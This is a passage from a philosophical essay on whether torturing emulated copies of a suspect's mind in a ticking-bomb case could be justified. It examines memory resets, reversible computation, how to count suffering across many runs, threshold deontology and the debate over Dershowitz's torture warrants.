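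He suggests the underlying principle that no psychological state I may be in tomorrow rules out my being in pain then, except a state such as unconsciousness in which I cannot feel pain at all. Many other fears depend more on a person's state of mind. A man who is terrified of heights has reason to be afraid if he learns that he will soon be on top of a mountain, but he loses most of that reason if somebody is going to cure his phobia first. Pain depends very little on what a person believes or remembers, so altering his beliefs or memories does not make the torture any less nasty.

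We have to extend Williams's argument to cover a reset, because his torturer removes the victim's memories before the torture, while the police remove the copy's memories of it afterwards. The argument seems to apply even more clearly to a reset, since the copy goes through all ten hours knowing who it is and what the police want it to betray. If losing every memory beforehand would not make the pain less frightening, losing ten hours of memory afterwards surely would not either.

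The same article contains a case that supports the opposite view of personal identity. Two people, A and B, are about to exchange memories and characters. Afterwards, one body will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. If A chooses selfishly, it seems sensible for him to send the money to B's body, which will have A's memories. This suggests that a person goes where his memories go, whereas the torturer's announcements suggest that he stays with his body. Williams cannot decide between the two views and says he finds this "rather disturbing".

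Williams's puzzle is about who will feel the pain, and it gives us no reason to think that pain stops mattering once nobody remembers it. A copy keeps its memories and stays on the same machine throughout a run, so both of Williams's cases give it reason to fear what is coming. Telling the copy that a painless run will start soon would not help. Williams says that hearing what will happen to other people, however many, might make him more horrified at the tyrant but could not change what he expects for himself. If the next run is instead the same person, the copy has learned only that it will feel better later.

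A puzzle posted online makes a similar point without relying on fear. It begins with someone who grabs a man called John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body to exactly the state they were in before. Anyone who thinks torture is wrong only because of its lasting effects has to say this hardly harmed Smith, which is very hard to believe.

Each later case in the puzzle changes one thing. In the second, a computer simulates Smith's brain under torture. In the third, it only replays a recording of that simulation. The fourth encrypts the recording with a lost key, and the fifth encrypts it so thoroughly that the computer is just writing random digits into its memory. Nobody could object to random digits, so the wrong must disappear somewhere in the sequence, most plausibly between the simulation and the recording, because replaying stored states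 does not compute Smith's thoughts again. If so, the police could watch a recording of a run without making the copy suffer a second time. Deleting the recording would not help the copy, since its suffering happened during the run.

### The case for discounting forgotten pain

The police could reply that doctors already treat forgotten pain as less important. In *Iatrogenic Torture*, the philosopher Joel Marks describes how his doctor offered him a sedative before a minor operation, to go with a painful injection of local anaesthetic. The sedative would not stop the pain, and patients who had it sometimes cried out, but Marks would not remember any of it. The doctor told him, "If you don't remember it, it didn't happen."

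Marks replied that nobody remembers anything after death, so by the same reasoning none of the pain in our lives ever happened. The doctor answered that dead people don't strictly fail to remember, because only a living person can remember or fail to remember. Marks wasn't convinced and turned down the sedative. He thought it might make the injection worse by leaving him unable to brace himself.

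Many patients would reasonably choose differently. Most people would prefer an unpleasant procedure that they forget to one they remember vividly, which shows that remembering is part of the harm. But if it were all of the harm, patients should also prefer ten hours of agony that they will forget to a pinprick that they will remember, and hardly anyone would. The injection was also going to last only about five seconds, and Marks could refuse the drug, whereas the copy in the standard case has no choice and the police are not hurting it for its own good.

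On AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, a reply about drugs of this kind says it is natural to suppose that the patient had the experience and then forgot it, just as the patient forgot the operation. It also mentions the possibility that later events can somehow undo earlier ones, and a "slightly less whacky" possibility that what an experience is like depends partly on its place in the person's whole life.

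A more believable version of this last idea is that the pain feels the same whatever comes later, but how much it matters depends on the life it belongs to. A climber's frostbite, for example, may seem worth it as part of reaching the summit. On this view, an hour of pain unconnected to anything later in a person's life might matter less than an hour that ruins his next ten years.

Whether looking at the whole life helps the police's case depends on whose life they have in mind. The original's life contains no torture. If we think of the copy as one person who keeps starting again from the saved file, each interrogation is a branch of his life that does not continue. But for the copy inside a run, the torture is most of what has happened since the scan, and nothing will come after it. People usually think a life that ends in torture has gone worse than one in which the victim recovers, so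 a run could count as worse when we consider the whole life.

The police have a better argument if they claim only that erasing the experience reduces the harm. A man who endures ten hours of torture may have nightmares for 30 years, and for some survivors those years may contain more suffering than the torture did. A utilitarian should then think it much less harmful to torture a copy and reset it than to torture the original and release him. This seems right, and if one of them were certain to be tortured, it would be a reason to choose the copy. But the copy still suffers ten hours of torture, which nobody would call a small harm if it happened to the original.

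### Running a computation backwards

A reset erases only the memory of a run, so the police might do better with a machine that could undo the run itself. An ordinary computer throws information away as it works, so it can't retrace its steps. A reversible computer keeps everything it needs to go back, as does a quantum computer until someone measures it.

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a quantum computer that simulates a person's brain and then runs the simulation backwards. Applying the forward computation *U* and then its exact reverse *U*⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing. Aaronson asks whether the simulated person has the same experiences twice, the second time in reverse, or has none at all, since the whole procedure leaves everything as it was.

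The text comes from a talk that Aaronson jokingly tells readers not to take seriously, and he doesn't claim to know the answer. But he explores a theory on which a conscious system has to keep producing decoherence that nobody can reverse. Decoherence happens when a quantum system leaves so many traces in its surroundings that its separate possibilities can no longer be recombined. A perfectly reversible simulation leaves no such traces, so on this theory it would not be conscious, even if it begged for its life. Aaronson adds that you could "uncompute" any torture you had performed on such a system, and wonders if the word should be "untorture".

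Aaronson's audience asked whether destroying every record of an atrocity would mean that it had never happened. He was willing to accept this, but said that destroying every record would require running that part of history backwards. Burning books and silencing witnesses would not be nearly enough, because the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth would still carry traces of the atrocity.

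This theory offers little support to a defender of resets. Aaronson suggests that a system is probably not conscious if it has what he calls a clean digital abstraction layer, a level of description that an outsider can copy without damaging the system and use to predict what it will do. The ones and zeros in an ordinary computer are an example. The police can save and reload the copy because it has such a layer, so on Aaronson's theory it was probably never conscious and they had no need to reset it. We are assuming that the copy is conscious, so we have to reject that part of the theory.

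The police could instead claim that a copy is conscious on an ordinary computer but not on a reversible one. Daniel Freeman's comments on the talk illustrate the difficulty with this claim. He could not see how a copy of him in a sealed, reversible simulation would experience a conversation any differently from him. Yet he also thought that simulating torture in such a box would be no worse than writing down the simulation's starting conditions. If the copy has experiences like his, it has already experienced ten hours of torture by the halfway point of the procedure. Running the machine backwards would prevent anyone from finding out about the torture, but the torture would still have happened.

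Aaronson's strangest example, the "Vaidman brain", is based on a thought experiment about a package that may contain a bomb, which will explode if anyone checks for it in the ordinary way. A quantum computer can check in a way that is nearly safe. It makes about 1/*ε* attempts, for some small *ε*, and each attempt has an *ε*² chance of setting the bomb off, so the total risk is about *ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, the computer makes about 100 attempts and the total risk is about 1%.

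In Aaronson's version, the computer asks a simulated person a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the computer can report it even though the simulation ran with a total probability of only *ε*. The probability is not kept this low if the answer is no. Aaronson asks whether the person was conscious only in the small fraction of possibilities in which the simulation ran, or whether we should count the whole system as conscious.

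In principle, the police could use this method to find out what the copy would say under torture, but they would probably still torture it several times. They might ask whether, after ten hours, it would name a building in the northern half of the city. If the answer was yes, there would be only about a 1% chance that the torture had run, but if it was no, the torture would probably have run. Finding one building among 100,000 takes about 17 such questions, and about half of the answers would be no, so the torture would probably run eight or nine times. The method would also be far too slow. With 100 attempts at six minutes each, a single question would take ten hours, and the police have only six hours.

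The reset in the standard case is much cruder, because the police load an old file and keep what the copy told them. An officer has written the address down, a search team is driving to it, and the computer has warmed the room. These are all records of the run, so the reset has not undone it. If the police reversed everything, including their own knowledge, they would lose the address and all knowledge of what had happened.

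In a case between these two, a reversible computer could copy out the address, which takes only 17 binary digits in a city of 100,000 buildings, and then reverse everything else. On Aaronson's theory, this might still mean that nobody was conscious. When a commenter asked whether one escaping photon would be enough to make a quantum computer conscious, Aaronson answered that a photon carries away too little information to matter. But if the copy was conscious while it ran, the police got the address by torturing someone.

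### Is ending a run a killing?

Resetting the copy also means ending a run, and the copy may see that as its death. Suppose the police want it to lose its last ten hours. They could edit out those memories and let it carry on. They could stop it and load the old file on the same machine. Or they could load the old file on a second machine and stop the first a moment later. Each method leaves one copy that remembers the scan and nothing since.

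Editing the memories looks like causing amnesia, while using the second machine looks like killing, because two conscious people briefly exist at once and one of them can beg the police not to switch him off. But it is hard to believe that the order in which a technician presses two buttons could determine whether someone forgets or dies.

Someone who agrees with Parfit can say that all three are memory loss, because nearly everything that matters about the copy survives in the next run. People lose an evening to drink or a sedative, and nobody thinks they have died. Even if the police delete the copy for good after finding the bomb, the original is still in his cell with all the memories he had when he was scanned.

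This argument is less convincing for longer runs. After 25 days, the copy might have given up its cause or come to hate the original for putting it there, and no one with those attitudes would survive the deletion. Someone who thinks each run is a separate person will go further and say that the police kill somebody every time they end one, but might think it less bad to end a life of ten hours than one of 40 years.

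Aaronson objects to the word "kill" here. He says that killing is normally irreversible, and that you can always restore an ordinary program from a backup. But the backup in the standard case comes from before the interrogation, so it cannot restore the copy as it was at the end of the run. If the police also save that final state, they have only paused the copy, without killing it or erasing its memory.

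The reset argument fails on all of these answers. If the reset is a loss of memory, the copy survives it, and the police have tortured someone who no longer remembers it. If the reset is a killing, they have tortured someone and then killed him, which we normally think is worse than torturing him and letting him go. Marks's doctor would have to agree that death does not cancel the pain, because he said that the dead do not really forget anything.

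It would also be strange if a killing could make torture acceptable. In a Carnegie Council interview with the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, the interviewer quotes Sussman's remark that we seem to hold an even stronger presumption against torture than against homicide. Wolfendale answers that the severity of the suffering is only part of the reason.

### Torture that leaves no marks

Officials have made a similar argument about methods they use on living prisoners. Poole (2006) reports in *Torture and rules* that Dershowitz described waterboarding as producing "a near-drowning experience but no physical after-effects". Poole calls this appeal to after-effects specious, because the physical effects are horrific during the waterboarding and because deliberately causing psychological harm can also be torture. Some of his readers also disputed Dershowitz's facts, and one listed seizures and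 brain damage among the possible effects of asphyxiation. Poole replied that the argument would be bogus even if Dershowitz was right about the after-effects.

In the historical survey *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali uses the term "clean" torture for methods that leave no marks. These methods are useful to an official who expects a doctor or a judge to examine the prisoner later. They make the torture harder to prove, though the prisoner may be in just as much pain.

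A reset goes further than any of them, because it also removes the only witness outside the police. The officers in New South Wales left their beating of the car thief out of their statements, but the thief still knew about it and could have told someone. A copy that has been reset will sincerely say that nobody has hurt it. The police could preserve the evidence by saving the final state of each run, so that someone independent could wake the copy and ask what the police did. But that copy would remember the torture, and waking it would bring back the suffering that the reset was supposed to spare it.

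## How to count the suffering of many runs

If pain that nobody remembers still counts, the police have to add up the pain of every run. The original argument makes the proportion premise easy to believe because it compares one captive with a crowd, and Mayerfeld notes that people sometimes make the crowd very large to strengthen the argument. Copying can also increase the number of captives, and only the supply of computers limits how many copies the police can torture.

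One machine has time for 60 ten-hour runs before the bomb explodes. If the police use torture in all of them, the total is 600 hours, or 25 days. A hundred machines have time for 6,000 runs, which would add up to 60,000 hours, or about 6.8 years, of torture in one afternoon.

### Hours of torture for each life

The benefit is 1,000 lives multiplied by the chance that torture saves them when gentler methods would not. The earlier estimates of that chance were 20%, and 8% for a suspect who has already resisted everything else.

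| Chance that torture saves the 1,000 | Average lives saved | Hours of torture per life, one machine | Hours of torture per life, 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 3 | 300 |
| 8% | 80 | 7.5 | 750 |
| 1% | 10 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 600 | 60,000 |

A verdict also requires comparing torture with death. Suppose someone would accept at most 100 hours of torture in return for several more decades of life. A utilitarian using that figure would approve of filling one machine if the chance of success were at least 0.6%, and a hundred machines if it were at least 60%. At 20%, the utilitarian would let the police fill one machine but not a hundred. If the figure were 1,000 hours, the minimum chances would fall to 0.06% and 6%, and the police could fill all hundred machines at 20% or even 8%. Both figures are invented, and some people might not accept any amount of torture to go on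 living.

The proportion premise is stricter than this, because it requires the harm prevented to be *far* greater. If that means ten times as great, and we keep the figure of 100 hours, torture on one machine must have a 6% chance of success to meet the premise. Using a hundred machines would fail the test even if torture were certain to work.

The totals also don't show how little the later runs achieve. The earlier example assumed a 60% chance that the suspect knew the address, which gave one run an 18% chance of producing it and ten independent runs a 58% chance. If the police could check every address, the first run would save 180 lives on average and the next nine about 400 more. All the remaining runs could add only about 17, because no number of runs can get the address from a man who doesn't know it. With a hundred machines, those remaining runs would contain 59,900 hours of torture,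 or about 3,500 hours for each extra life. The police would therefore do much better to judge each run by what it adds than to ask whether 1,000 lives outweigh the whole programme.

Using many machines at once makes it harder to stop in time. The first hundred runs would all finish after six minutes, so the copies would have suffered for 1,000 hours before an officer could read any of the answers.

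### Ten hours or six minutes

All these figures measure time as the copy experiences it. A ten-hour run takes six minutes of clock time, so 6,000 runs take 600 hours of machine time. If clock time is the right measure of pain, the total across a hundred machines is 25 days instead of 6.8 years.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) disagrees with the view, probably held by most people, that experienced time is what matters in measuring suffering. According to one theory he considers, time seems to slow down, as people report it doing in car accidents, when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. He sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster.

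Mogensen also discusses a similar case, in which probes record everything that happens in a woman's brain throughout her life, and after her death a computer simulates that life several times at different speeds. The simulated woman has the same experiences each time and can't tell how fast the simulation is running, so it seems that each life must contain the same amount of pain. Mogensen replies that to call two experiences indistinguishable, we first have to decide how their moments correspond. The experiences are very different if we match moments by clock time, and if we match them by how much of the life seems to have passed, we have already assumed that experienced time is what counts.

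This is a good reply to that argument, but it does not show that the police are right to count only six minutes of suffering. Mogensen does not claim to have shown that clock time is the right measure, and he takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself. The copy also has ten hours' worth of thoughts during a run, and spends them wanting it to stop. If the pain amounted to only six minutes, it would be hard to explain why the police expected it to break a man who could easily hold out for that long.

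### Whether an exact repeat adds anything

If the emulation is deterministic and the police do exactly the same thing each time, all 60 runs on one machine will be identical. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. Sixty identical ten-hour runs contain 600 hours of torture under Duplication but only ten hours under Unification.

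Bostrom defends Duplication partly by its moral consequences. On Unification, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so the pain gives us no reason to object to making the copy. Torturing a man would also add no pain if an exact copy of his tortured brain already existed in a distant galaxy. Bostrom adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance will have produced every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could then add any pain.

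Bruno (2008), a contributor to an internet mailing list, called this "wishful thinking". The objection has some force, since a theory of consciousness could be true and still have terrible implications. But Bostrom thinks the question gets part of its meaning from its implications, so we cannot settle it before considering them. He also has an argument that does not depend on morality. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1, and we trust our own reading because such mistakes are rare. On Unification, however, each possible experience happens only once, so mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones, and our reading would be very weak evidence of the true temperature.

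Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap one small piece at a time until all the matter has changed places. You never jump across the table, but you finish at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends from the start. Bostrom answers that there were two matching experiences throughout, one at each end, and that swapping the pieces does not merge them.

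The total suffering depends on how the police's computers duplicate their work. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other. There are two minds once each half could behave differently from the other if it received different inputs. So a police computer that performs every small operation twice and immediately combines the results, to check for errors, is still running one copy. But if two separate computers each run the whole interrogation and a technician compares the results at the end, two copies suffer. If the police did this for all 6,000 runs, they would cause 120,000 hours of torture.

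Counting experiences is different from counting people. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether trillions of replicas would each have their own awareness or together form a single awareness that experiences trillions of times more than we do. If the 60 runs formed a single awareness, there would be one victim but no less suffering.

### Repeated lives and varied runs

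Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. We can emulate the rest of her life once or *N* times, and nobody outside the computer will notice the difference. If each life has value *V*, *N* runs are worth *NV*. But Kent also describes the intuition that repeating Alice's life adds nothing once it has happened, which he calls "replication futility". A weaker intuition, "replication inferiority", is that *N* repeats are worth less than the lives of *N* different people. Someone who accepts Duplication can still hold either intuition, because experiences can be distinct without each adding value. Kent sees no good reason to treat lives that run one after another differently from lives that run at the same time.

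Kent considers only lives worth living, and his reasons for discounting repeats do not transfer well to torture. He finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less interesting than one with a billion different people, but being less interesting would not excuse a second torture session. He also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice *N* lives when *N* people could have had one each. With torture, fairness is a reason to count repeats more heavily, because it seems worse to make one person suffer 60 times than to make 60 people suffer once each.

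Even if exactly repeating the same suffering adds nothing to the total, this does not help the police much. The police learn nothing new from an exact repeat, so they have to change the questions, the interrogator or the approach. The copy then has different experiences, which count separately even on Unification. If all 6,000 runs still begin with the same ten minutes, someone who accepts Unification can count those minutes once, but this reduces the total only from 60,000 hours to about 59,000.

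Kent's argument might support a larger discount. He points out that if an exact repeat of Alice's life is worth nothing, a repeat in which one spot in her vision briefly changes shade can't be worth much more. Replication futility should therefore apply, at least roughly, to runs that are nearly the same. But the runs that differ least, which get the largest discount, are the least likely to produce a new answer.

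The police could also reduce the total by torturing one copy for nine hours, saving its state, and trying 60 different final hours from that file, instead of starting again after every run. The nine hours would happen only once, so the total would be 69 hours instead of 600, even on Duplication. But each of the 60 copies would wake up remembering nine hours of torture. Their answers would also be even less independent, because they would share that history as well as the suspect's mind.

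### Objections to adding up

Some philosophers would say that the police are wrong to compare totals at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes the view that we cannot add a wrong done to one person to a wrong done to another, because nobody suffers the combined wrong. On this view, if each run is a separate person, 6,000 runs are no worse than one. That would help the police, but by the same reasoning 1,000 deaths are no worse than one, and the ticking-bomb argument loses most of its appeal. Few deontologists go this far. If all the runs belong to one person, the view does not help the police, because he suffers all 60,000 hours even though he never remembers more than ten.

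A more common view is that people have a right not to be used for others' benefit without their consent. The police violate this right in the first run, so keeping the total suffering low is not enough to justify the interrogation.

McMahan relies on the terrorist's responsibility, not on the number of lives, but he thinks there is a limit to how much suffering a responsible person is liable to. Suppose the bomber's limit is 100 hours. If every copy is the bomber, the limit applies to all the runs combined, and the police reach it after ten runs. If each copy is a different person who is just as guilty, each has its own limit of 100 hours, so the police could make more torture permissible by making more copies, which is hard to believe.

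### A threshold number of lives

Deontologists who want to allow torture in the worst emergencies can set a threshold. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes Michael Moore's version, in which it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would have better consequences. If enough people are in danger, torture becomes permissible and perhaps even a duty. An absolutist forbids even the first run, however many people will die.

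If the threshold is 500 lives, the standard case passes when we count all 1,000 people at risk, but not when we count the lives that torture would save on average. With a 20% chance of success, that average is only 200, and it would take a 50% chance to reach 500.

It also matters whether the threshold is fixed. With a fixed threshold, an emergency that justifies one run lifts the ban on all 6,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how we should reason once the threshold is met, though one option is to weigh consequences as a utilitarian would. On a sliding scale, a worse wrong needs a higher threshold. If one run required saving 100 lives and the number rose in proportion, saving 200 lives on average would justify two runs, and 6,000 runs would require saving 600,000. A sliding scale is more plausible for copies because it doesn't treat thousands of runs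 as one. But the Encyclopedia warns that it may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm we personally cause.

Alexander objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary, with no reason to set it at 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. A precise number also gives officials a perverse incentive. If the threshold is 1,001 and the police know that the bomb is in a district of 1,000 people, they could make torture permissible by sending in one more person. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) summarises Alexander as worrying that thresholds are "alien additions" to the theory they are supposed to save.

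A threshold could be vague and still be real, just as there are clearly tall and clearly short people without an exact height that divides them. But a vague threshold leaves officials a lot of room to argue. As *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* points out, once people accept that saving some number of lives can justify torture, they go on to debate how serious the danger has to be. With copies, officials can also argue about the number of runs. If they are allowed one run and it fails, the same 1,000 people are still in danger, and a second run will seem no worse than the first.

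## Torture warrants and whether courts could authorise runs

Requiring a judge's permission might stop officials from lowering the threshold for themselves. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), Alan Dershowitz proposed that officials who want to torture a captive in a ticking-bomb emergency should first have to obtain a torture warrant, a judge's authorisation of torture in a particular case. The warrant would cover only non-lethal methods. Dershowitz would also accept a senior politician's signature, because he cares most that an identifiable person takes responsibility. For the United States, *When torture is the least evil of terrible options* (Dershowitz, 2004) suggests the president, the defence secretary or the chief justice. The UN convention rules out any such warrant, but we can still ask whether warrants would reduce torture and whether they could work for copies.

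### Two separate claims

In *The Torture Warrant*, a reply to the law professor Marcy Strauss, Dershowitz (2004) complains that critics treat two of his claims as one. The first is a prediction that officials facing a real ticking bomb would use torture whatever the law said. The second is that if they are going to use it anyway, it is better for them to do so openly, with a judge's approval, written records and limits. He says he opposes torture and wants less of it, so someone could support warrants without accepting the ticking-bomb argument.

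Dershowitz has not always been so neutral. In an interview quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dershowitz and the “Ticking Time-Bomb” Fantasy*, he discussed torturing someone to save a kidnapped child with two hours of oxygen left, and said "it would be the right thing to do".

An American case supports Dershowitz's prediction. Police arrested a kidnapper who had come to collect a ransom, and when he refused to say where his victim was, they choked him and twisted his arm until he told them. Nobody charged the officers, and in 1984 a federal appeals court described them as "a group of concerned officers acting in a reasonable manner". Dershowitz also predicts that the public would approve of torture in a real emergency, which is less certain. In a poll he cites, taken after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, 63% of Americans said torture was never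 acceptable, even for a suspect believed to know of an imminent attack, though they might answer differently during a real emergency.

Whether the prediction holds for copies depends on who has the equipment. While scanners and fast enough computers are rare, a government could keep them away from interrogators, so the police wouldn't inevitably torture copies. If emulation became cheap and common, the prediction would be much more plausible, because an officer could torture a copy at his desk without anyone hearing.

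The claim about accountability seems stronger for copies than for people. A computer can record everything in a run, count the runs, and stop each one exactly when the judge has ordered. A human torturer's supervisor has much less information. The copy also has no body to injure, so the police could not accidentally cripple it.

But these benefits don't require a torture warrant. A legislature could require full recording and strict time limits whenever the police run a copy, even for a friendly interview, and still ban torture. The recordings would help prosecutors catch officers who broke the ban. Dershowitz's argument for openness is therefore a good reason to record every run, but not to authorise torture.

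### Would warrants mean less torture?

Dershowitz expects warrants to make torture rarer, shorter and less severe. He cannot see how they could increase it, since they only add another stage of review. He points out that in the early 1960s the attorney general could approve a national security wiretap without a judge, and the Kennedy administration tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Dershowitz thinks no agent today would request a warrant for such a tap, and that no judge would approve it.

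Strauss expects warrants to lead to more torture. Dershowitz replies that she has no evidence, though he would reconsider his proposal if she proved right. Either could be right. Suppose officials secretly torture ten captives a year. If they applied for a warrant each time, judges refused half the applications and the officials obeyed, the number would fall to five. But officials who now obey the ban might also apply. If they made 20 applications and judges again refused half, the total would rise to 15.

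The literary scholar Elaine Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, doubts that judges would refuse anything like half of applications for torture warrants. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents had refused only one of about 25,000 applications in 25 years. Dershowitz answers that this ignores the applications agents never make because they expect to lose. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, government lawyers did not seek a national security warrant against Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student already in custody, because they thought a judge would refuse. This is a fair reply, although other critics use the same case to argue that warrants stop agents from acting when they should.

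Because one warrant could cover many runs of a copy, the number of warrants would be a poor measure of the amount of torture. If a court issued ten warrants in a year and each covered 60 runs, the police could torture copies 600 times. If each covered the 6,000 runs possible on a hundred machines, they could do so 60,000 times. A court that reported only the number of warrants would seem equally cautious in both cases.

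Scarry also denies that warrants would improve accountability. Officials who torture without a warrant would keep no more records than they do now, and those with a warrant would leave a record that nobody is likely to examine closely, because a judge has already approved what they did. She notes that search warrants have often protected officers from trespass suits. Dershowitz's best answer is that written authorisation prevents people from blaming each other. At Abu Ghraib, he says, senior officials hinted that soldiers should do whatever was necessary and then denied having approved anything. A warrant system would stop soldiers from claiming they had secret permission and ministers who had signed a warrant from claiming ignorance.

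That would also help with copies, but only for runs that go through the official system. An officer could load the scan on an unregistered machine and leave nothing in the log. A court can issue a writ of habeas corpus, which orders officials to bring a living prisoner before a judge. The police could obey a similar order for a copy while another copy of the same man was being tortured elsewhere.

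Auditors might also struggle to review the official runs. Sixty runs of ten hours produce 600 hours of recordings, which would take one person 15 working weeks to watch at normal speed. Watching 6,000 runs would take about 30 years. Software could search the recordings for breaches, but someone would have to check that the police had not chosen software that missed them.

### How the exception could grow

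Judge Richard Posner thinks officials should sometimes torture, but he would keep the ban without enforcing it in extreme cases. He fears officials would test the limits of any written exception, and says that "having been regularized, the practice will become regular". Dershowitz replies that "extreme circumstances" can also expand without limit, and that Posner's approach would encourage officials to break the law in secret.

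Dershowitz also responds to an older version of Posner's argument. In 1944, the US Supreme Court upheld the army's wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, arguing that a bad military order ends with the emergency, but a court ruling approving it leaves a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". Dershowitz thinks the ruling became infamous because the Court had openly approved the policy, and that it now serves as a warning. That may be true, but the warning came too late for the people the army had removed. His argument also depends on the public learning what the court allowed, which is much less likely if the rulings and recordings are secret.

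In a letter replying to Dershowitz, the philosopher Bob Brecher asks why a society that tortures one person to prevent mass casualties would not torture another to save three kidnapped civilians. Wagner points out in *The justification of torture* that Dershowitz's own examples already include a case with only one victim, in a box with two hours of oxygen.

The threshold could fall faster for copies. Another run needs only electricity and six minutes of machine time. It leaves no injured prisoner for a doctor, relative or journalist to see, and no images would become public unless somebody leaked the recordings. The police could also make the tempting argument that if torturing a copy is less serious than torturing a man, a smaller emergency would justify it. Each warrant could then make a slightly weaker application look normal next time.

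### Breaking the law and facing trial

The main alternative to warrants is to keep the ban and let an official who breaks it explain himself to a jury. Scarry defends this alternative against Dershowitz, who assumes that people would torture to save a city but would hesitate if they might go to prison for it. She replies that soldiers have often given their lives for others, and far more people have done so than have been willing to torture, so someone who really believed he could save a city would surely risk prison.

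She also thinks the risk of prison helps an official judge how certain he is. If he is willing to torture a captive because he is sure the captive has the information, he should be sure enough to give up his own freedom for it. If he hesitates, he should doubt that the captive knows anything. A warrant removes this test, unless the judge who signs it also agrees to go to jail.

The test would be useful because officials are often wrong about who knows what. Scarry says the United States detained 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists, without access to lawyers, in the two and a half years after 11 September. Prosecutors charged three of them with terrorism-related acts, and courts acquitted two of the three.

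In *Tortured Reasoning*, an essay in the same book as Scarry's, Dershowitz (2004) replies that the outcome of a trial after the event would depend mostly on luck. No prosecutor would charge a torturer who acted on a hunch or a prejudice and turned out to be right, but a jury might convict one who had excellent evidence and turned out to be wrong. Dershowitz thinks responsibility should depend on what the official knew at the time. He compares the decision to shooting down a hijacked airliner, which nobody would leave to an anonymous pilot if there was time to ask someone senior.

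He has a point, and copying would make the problem worse. On the earlier figures, an officer who tortured one copy would have an 18% chance of getting the true address. If he tortured ten, the chance could be as high as 58%. Torturing more copies would make him more likely to have a success to show the jury, and he might mention only the run that worked.

Copying also makes Scarry's test more valuable. Most people find it hard to hurt somebody in front of them, and that reluctance gives an officer a reason to check his evidence. An officer who starts a software interrogator and reads the results six minutes later may feel very little reluctance, so the threat of prison would be one of the few things that made him stop and think.

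Scarry adds that we can hold torturers to account without warrants, because Amnesty International, newspapers and UN investigators already document torture. But they depend heavily on former prisoners' accounts, and a reset copy would not remember its interrogation. Someone other than the police would therefore have to keep the recordings of its runs.

Dershowitz worries that governments rarely punish torture afterwards. General Paul Aussaresses wrote a book about how he had tortured Algerians for the French army, and French prosecutors charged him with justifying torture, not with committing it. Wagner complains that Dershowitz leaves out France's general amnesty for crimes in the Algerian War. The amnesty explains the prosecutors' choice, but it also supports Dershowitz's point, because Aussaresses never stood trial for the torture.

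### What else depends on the ban

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004), in *Torture and Positive Law*, argues that even a few cases of lawful torture would damage the rest of the law. He calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, a rule that has its own legal effect and also sums up the spirit of a wider area of law. Habeas corpus is another of his examples, because it frees prisoners and represents the law's general commitment to liberty. The torture ban represents the principle that law may be forceful but will not rule through brutality and terror.

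*Rochin v. California* (1952) shows how judges use the ban. Police had a doctor force an emetic into a suspect's stomach to recover morphine capsules he had swallowed. The Supreme Court rejected the evidence, calling such methods "too close to the rack and the screw". If judges could sometimes authorise the rack, a police lawyer could reply that the law allows much worse than an emetic. Waldron thinks courts would then treat brutality as a technical question and answer it differently in different cases.

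Waldron's prediction may exaggerate the danger. The US Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion, but American law still protects personal liberty. A defender of warrants could argue that the torture ban would also survive a rare exception. But a suspension of habeas corpus is meant to be temporary, whereas torture warrants would be a permanent part of the law.

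Dershowitz might also say that regulating torture is a victory for the rule of law, since it brings a secret practice under legal control. Waldron answers that people fear being terrorised by a modern state as well as its unregulated power, and a state that issues a warrant first can still terrorise them.

Warrants that covered only copies might do the same damage, even if the legislature said that the ban still protected every human body. We are assuming that the copy is conscious and remembers life as a man. The legislature would therefore have to say that the copy is not a person, which might also remove protection from copies who live peacefully and have never been near a bomb. Otherwise it would have to accept that officials may sometimes torture persons, which is exactly the exception that Waldron fears.

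Waldron also uses the example of Somerset's case, in which an eighteenth-century English court freed an enslaved African whose owner had brought him to England from Virginia. Lord Mansfield held that slavery was so odious that only explicit legislation could support it. The police might claim that an ordinary warrant to search a suspect's data already allows them to run his scan and hurt the copy. Mansfield's reasoning suggests that a judge should reject this claim unless legislation explicitly grants that power.

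### Who would carry out the torture?

Brecher's *Torture and the Ticking Bomb* (2007) objects to the respectability that Dershowitz's arguments give torture. In his earlier letter, Brecher distinguishes one person's terrible decision to torture from torturing as a job. Someone who tortures once in an emergency may properly feel guilt, remorse or at least doubt, but a professional torturer cannot feel that way every working day. Similarly, a doctor who has to choose whom to save after a disaster is in a very different position from one who helps a torturer keep his victim alive.

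A defender of warrants could argue that copying would let the police avoid the need for professional torturers. They could scan a decent officer before his first interrogation and start every run from that scan. He would begin each run with no memory of having tortured anyone, so he would never become hardened, and this would prevent the decline that Luban describes in the Argentine interrogators.

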